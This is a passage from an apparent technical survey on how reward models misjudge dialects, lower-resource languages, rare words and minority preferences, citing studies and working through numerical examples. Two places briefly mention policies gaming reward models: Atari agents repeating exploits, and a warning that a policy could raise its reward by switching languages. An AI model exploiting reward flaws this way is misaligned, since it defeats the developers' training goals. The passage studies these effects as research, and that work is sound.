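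The three runs also differed after DPO, because Sahoo and colleagues made the penalty for moving away from the DPO policy proportional to the same β. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of cautious DPO from that of a stronger penalty later.

A high β may still offer little protection in the next stage. It keeps the policy near the reference model, but the reward models' training data may already cover the reference model's maths answers poorly. A fairer test would apply the same later penalty to every policy, try more values of β with several runs of each, and compare the number of correct answers directly.

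## Dialects, languages and minority preferences with little data

In most of the cases so far, a reward model overvalued something rare, but it can also undervalue rare text, and a policy trained on its scores then learns to avoid that text. Dialects and smaller languages are the best-studied examples, though the evidence is mixed on whether reward models overvalue or undervalue them.

### African American Language

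In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used rules to translate the prompts and both answers in 1,843 RewardBench comparisons into the dialect. Some rules change grammar, such as leaving out "is", and others change spelling to reflect pronunciation. Using a classifier, they found very little of the dialect in the public preference data used to train these reward models.

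Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal in mainstream English, but after translation it preferred an answer that supplied "1234".

Both answers in each pair were in the dialect, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that reward models undervalue it. To test for that, Mire and colleagues compared each answer's score with the score of its translation. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher on average, with effect sizes of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They also scored mainstream answers higher when the prompt was in the dialect.

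The results were different for texts written by people. On 2,365 pairs, most of them a tweet in the dialect and its mainstream paraphrase, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Mire and colleagues note that these texts had no prompts and were unlike chatbot answers.

In the first dataset, rules converted mainstream English into the dialect, while in the second, people rewrote the dialect into mainstream English. A reward model that penalises awkward rewriting would tend to favour the original text in both. The rule-based versions also resembled the dialect only weakly. The classifier gave them a 10% probability of being African American Language, compared with 6% for the mainstream originals and 39% for the dialect texts that people wrote.

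A lower score for an answer in the dialect may not be an error. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is harder to defend, since a good translation shouldn't change which answer is better.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in Standard English and in a dialect, each followed by the same correct answer. The differences in score were small, and their direction depended on the subject. When the question was in Standard English, the answer scored 0.43 points higher on algorithm problems but 0.14 points lower on planning problems. These differences matter little for training, because only the question changed, and training a policy doesn't change the questions its users ask.

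### Lower accuracy is not the same as lower scores

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages. Compared with English, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for language models prompted to act as judges, and by more than 8% for trained reward models and DPO policies. One reward model was right about 80% of the time in Spanish and 64% in Hebrew. Part of the drop may come from poor translation, since a better translation program raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points.

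*CroCo* (2026) reports that a recent Skywork reward model does better on M-RewardBench than the models originally tested on it. *Lost in Translation* (2026) extends this kind of test to models that judge images and text, in 25 languages.

These benchmarks measure only which answer gets the higher score. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) also compared the scores themselves, using the same reading test in 122 languages. The bad version of each test combined a passage, question and answer choices that didn't belong together. In languages with less training data, the good version tended to score lower than in other languages, and the bad version higher.

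Suppose a reward model gives a good answer 8 and a bad one 2 in English, but gives the same answers 6 and 4 in Swahili. The average is 5 in both languages, but the gap shrinks from 6 points to 2. A model that can't judge quality well in a language would produce this pattern because it would give most answers a middling score, undervaluing good answers and overvaluing bad ones.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) scored identical content in 23 languages and found that four trained reward models gave higher scores in languages with a smaller share of the web. The rank correlation was −0.81, and English scored lowest. This result seems to contradict the idea that sparse data lowers scores.

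However, Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answer from each pair, so they may have measured only half of the pattern that Son and colleagues found. Zhou and colleagues' category averages partly support this. Greek answers outscored English ones by about 1.5 standard deviations on safety and 1.6 on difficult chat questions, the two categories where English scored lowest, but by only 0.8 on ordinary chat and 0.5 on reasoning. Scoring the better answers too would show whether the smaller languages get higher scores in general.

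The shift matters most when developers use one cut-off for every language. With such a cut-off, one reward model accepted 23% of English answers in the safety category and 67% of Ukrainian ones. The shift matters less in reinforcement learning, because adding a constant to the score of every answer to a Hindi prompt doesn't change the best policy. Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy could raise its reward by switching languages. Testing this would require answers in different languages to the same prompt, but they translated the prompts along with the answers.

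### Common words and rare ones

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There are about 128,000 such answers for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. They also asked for the best and the worst thing ever. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to words more common in English.

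| Question | Frequency alone | After allowing for positive or negative meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Positive words are more common, which explains much of the effect for the two positive questions. But the effect persists when the question asks for the worst thing, so reward models do seem to favour common words to some extent. This is only indirect evidence about coverage, because Christian and colleagues measured word frequency in general English rather than in the preference data. They suspect that the preference comes from the language models that the reward models were built on. Common words may also be better answers. There are exceptions, such as "sonder", a word coined in 2012, which one model ranked close to "love".

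Some words for minority groups scored extremely low. One model gave "homosexuals" almost the lowest score of any token, below "jihadists", though it is an odd answer to the question rather than one of the worst. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training answers. If so, the data lack good answers that mention these groups, and the reward model has learned to treat the words themselves as signs of a bad answer.

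### Ten times as much data from one group

A minority can also lose out when its preferences differ from the majority's, even if the data covers every kind of behaviour well. Lin and Brown (2026) tested this in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, using simulated robots and simulated judges. In one task, the majority wanted a robot to stay still and the minority wanted it to move fast, but both wanted it to avoid forbidden areas. The majority supplied ten times as many comparisons as the minority.

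Everyone agreed that safe behaviour was better than unsafe behaviour, and the learned reward correctly scored it higher. Among safe behaviours, it gave higher scores to those the majority preferred. Lin and Brown proved that once one group's share of the data is large enough, the learned ranking matches that group's ranking exactly.

Suppose that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the majority values slow movement one point above fast movement, and the minority values fast movement one point above slow. If the majority provides ten times as many comparisons as the minority, slow movement wins 69% of all comparisons, so the fitted score puts it 0.8 points ahead. The correct difference for the minority is −1, so the error is 1.8 points. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions leaves the error unchanged, because the reward model's input doesn't identify whose preference it is predicting.

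### Why the error can go either way

In the two-feature example from the section on long answers, the reward model overvalued a long bad answer by one point and undervalued a short good one by the same amount. If we replace length with standard spelling, a good answer in a dialect loses a point because it lacks a feature that good answers usually had.

Whether a reward model overvalues or undervalues rare text depends on whether the text has more or less of the features it learned to reward. *One Bias After Another* describes a similar preference for "familiar" phrasing typical of the model families that wrote much of the public preference data. Random text, which also lacks such features, scored low in the gibberish experiments.

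Unfamiliarity can have opposite effects in the same reward models. Zhou and colleagues measured how surprising each answer was to the underlying language model. Languages with more surprising text got higher scores on average, but within a single language, more surprising chat answers mostly got lower scores.

Prejudice among human judges may be a separate cause. Mire and colleagues cite research in which annotators were more likely to label tweets in African American Language as offensive. A reward model could learn this prejudice even from plentiful data, and more comparisons from the same judges would reinforce it.

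### Why training hides undervalued answers

Suppose the reference model writes 10% of its answers in a dialect, and these are as good as the others. The table shows their share at the optimum under a KL penalty if the reward model scores the dialect answers one point too high or too low.

| β | Share if one point too high | Share if one point too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 1.5% |
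| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.0005% |

If developers send 1,000 of the policy's answers to human judges, an overvalued kind of answer will appear hundreds of times. At β = 0.1, they would have to sample about 200,000 answers to see one undervalued answer. Continued human judgements corrected the Atari agents' exploits because the agents kept repeating them, but such judgements do little to correct the undervaluing of answers that the policy almost never gives.

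The average true reward doesn't reveal the error either. It stays the same in this example because the policy replaces good answers with equally good ones, and only the users who wanted the dialect are worse off. Experiments that look for a falling gold score are therefore much better at finding overvalued answers than undervalued ones, which may partly explain why research has found so many more examples of overvaluation. Pessimism would lower the scores of the undervalued answers further, as it does for the rare good answers that preference training can lose.

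### What the corrections achieved

Lin and Brown tested separate models, using a method that infers a hidden variable from each user's comparisons, learns a different skill for each value of that variable, and trains a second policy to choose among the skills for a new task. When one group supplied ten times the data, average performance fell by less than 0.02 on a scale where 1 is the reward of a method that knows the safety rule. It fell by at least 0.1 when they instead combined a single learned reward with the new task's reward. The method needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, and its only language test used one question and three categories of answer.

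Reweighting would solve only part of the problem. If the two groups in the slow-and-fast example had equal weight, the fitted gap would be zero. This would remove the majority's advantage, but the score would still be one point wrong for each group. Reweighting is more promising for dialects and languages, because the reward model can identify the dialect or language from the text.

Zhou and colleagues subtracted a separate constant from the scores in each language, which reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 61% on average. Mixed-language text can make this correction fail. When they wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%. Subtracting a constant also can't restore the gap between the scores of good and bad answers if that gap has shrunk.

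More data is the obvious remedy, but neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang retrained a reward model on text in the dialect. Reward models are more accurate in languages with more data, which suggests that adding data might help, but the difference could have other causes. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests that consistent scoring depends on the language that dominated the base model's original training. If so, new preference data alone may not be enough.

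Mainstream data may also transfer poorly to dialects. Yang compared how training on different texts would change a base language model. The same text in two dialects produced less similar changes (a similarity of 0.35) than two unrelated texts in standard English (0.57). Deleting 15% of the letters from a standard text had about the same effect as changing its dialect, so the result may reflect unfamiliar spelling more than grammar.

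Developers could adapt the flipped pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used against jargon by pairing good answers in a dialect with bad answers in standard English. Speakers of the dialect would need to write or check the dialect answers, since rule-based translations may teach the reward model about awkward translations instead of the dialect. Developers would also have to seek out these answers, because a policy trained on the old reward model's scores will rarely write them.
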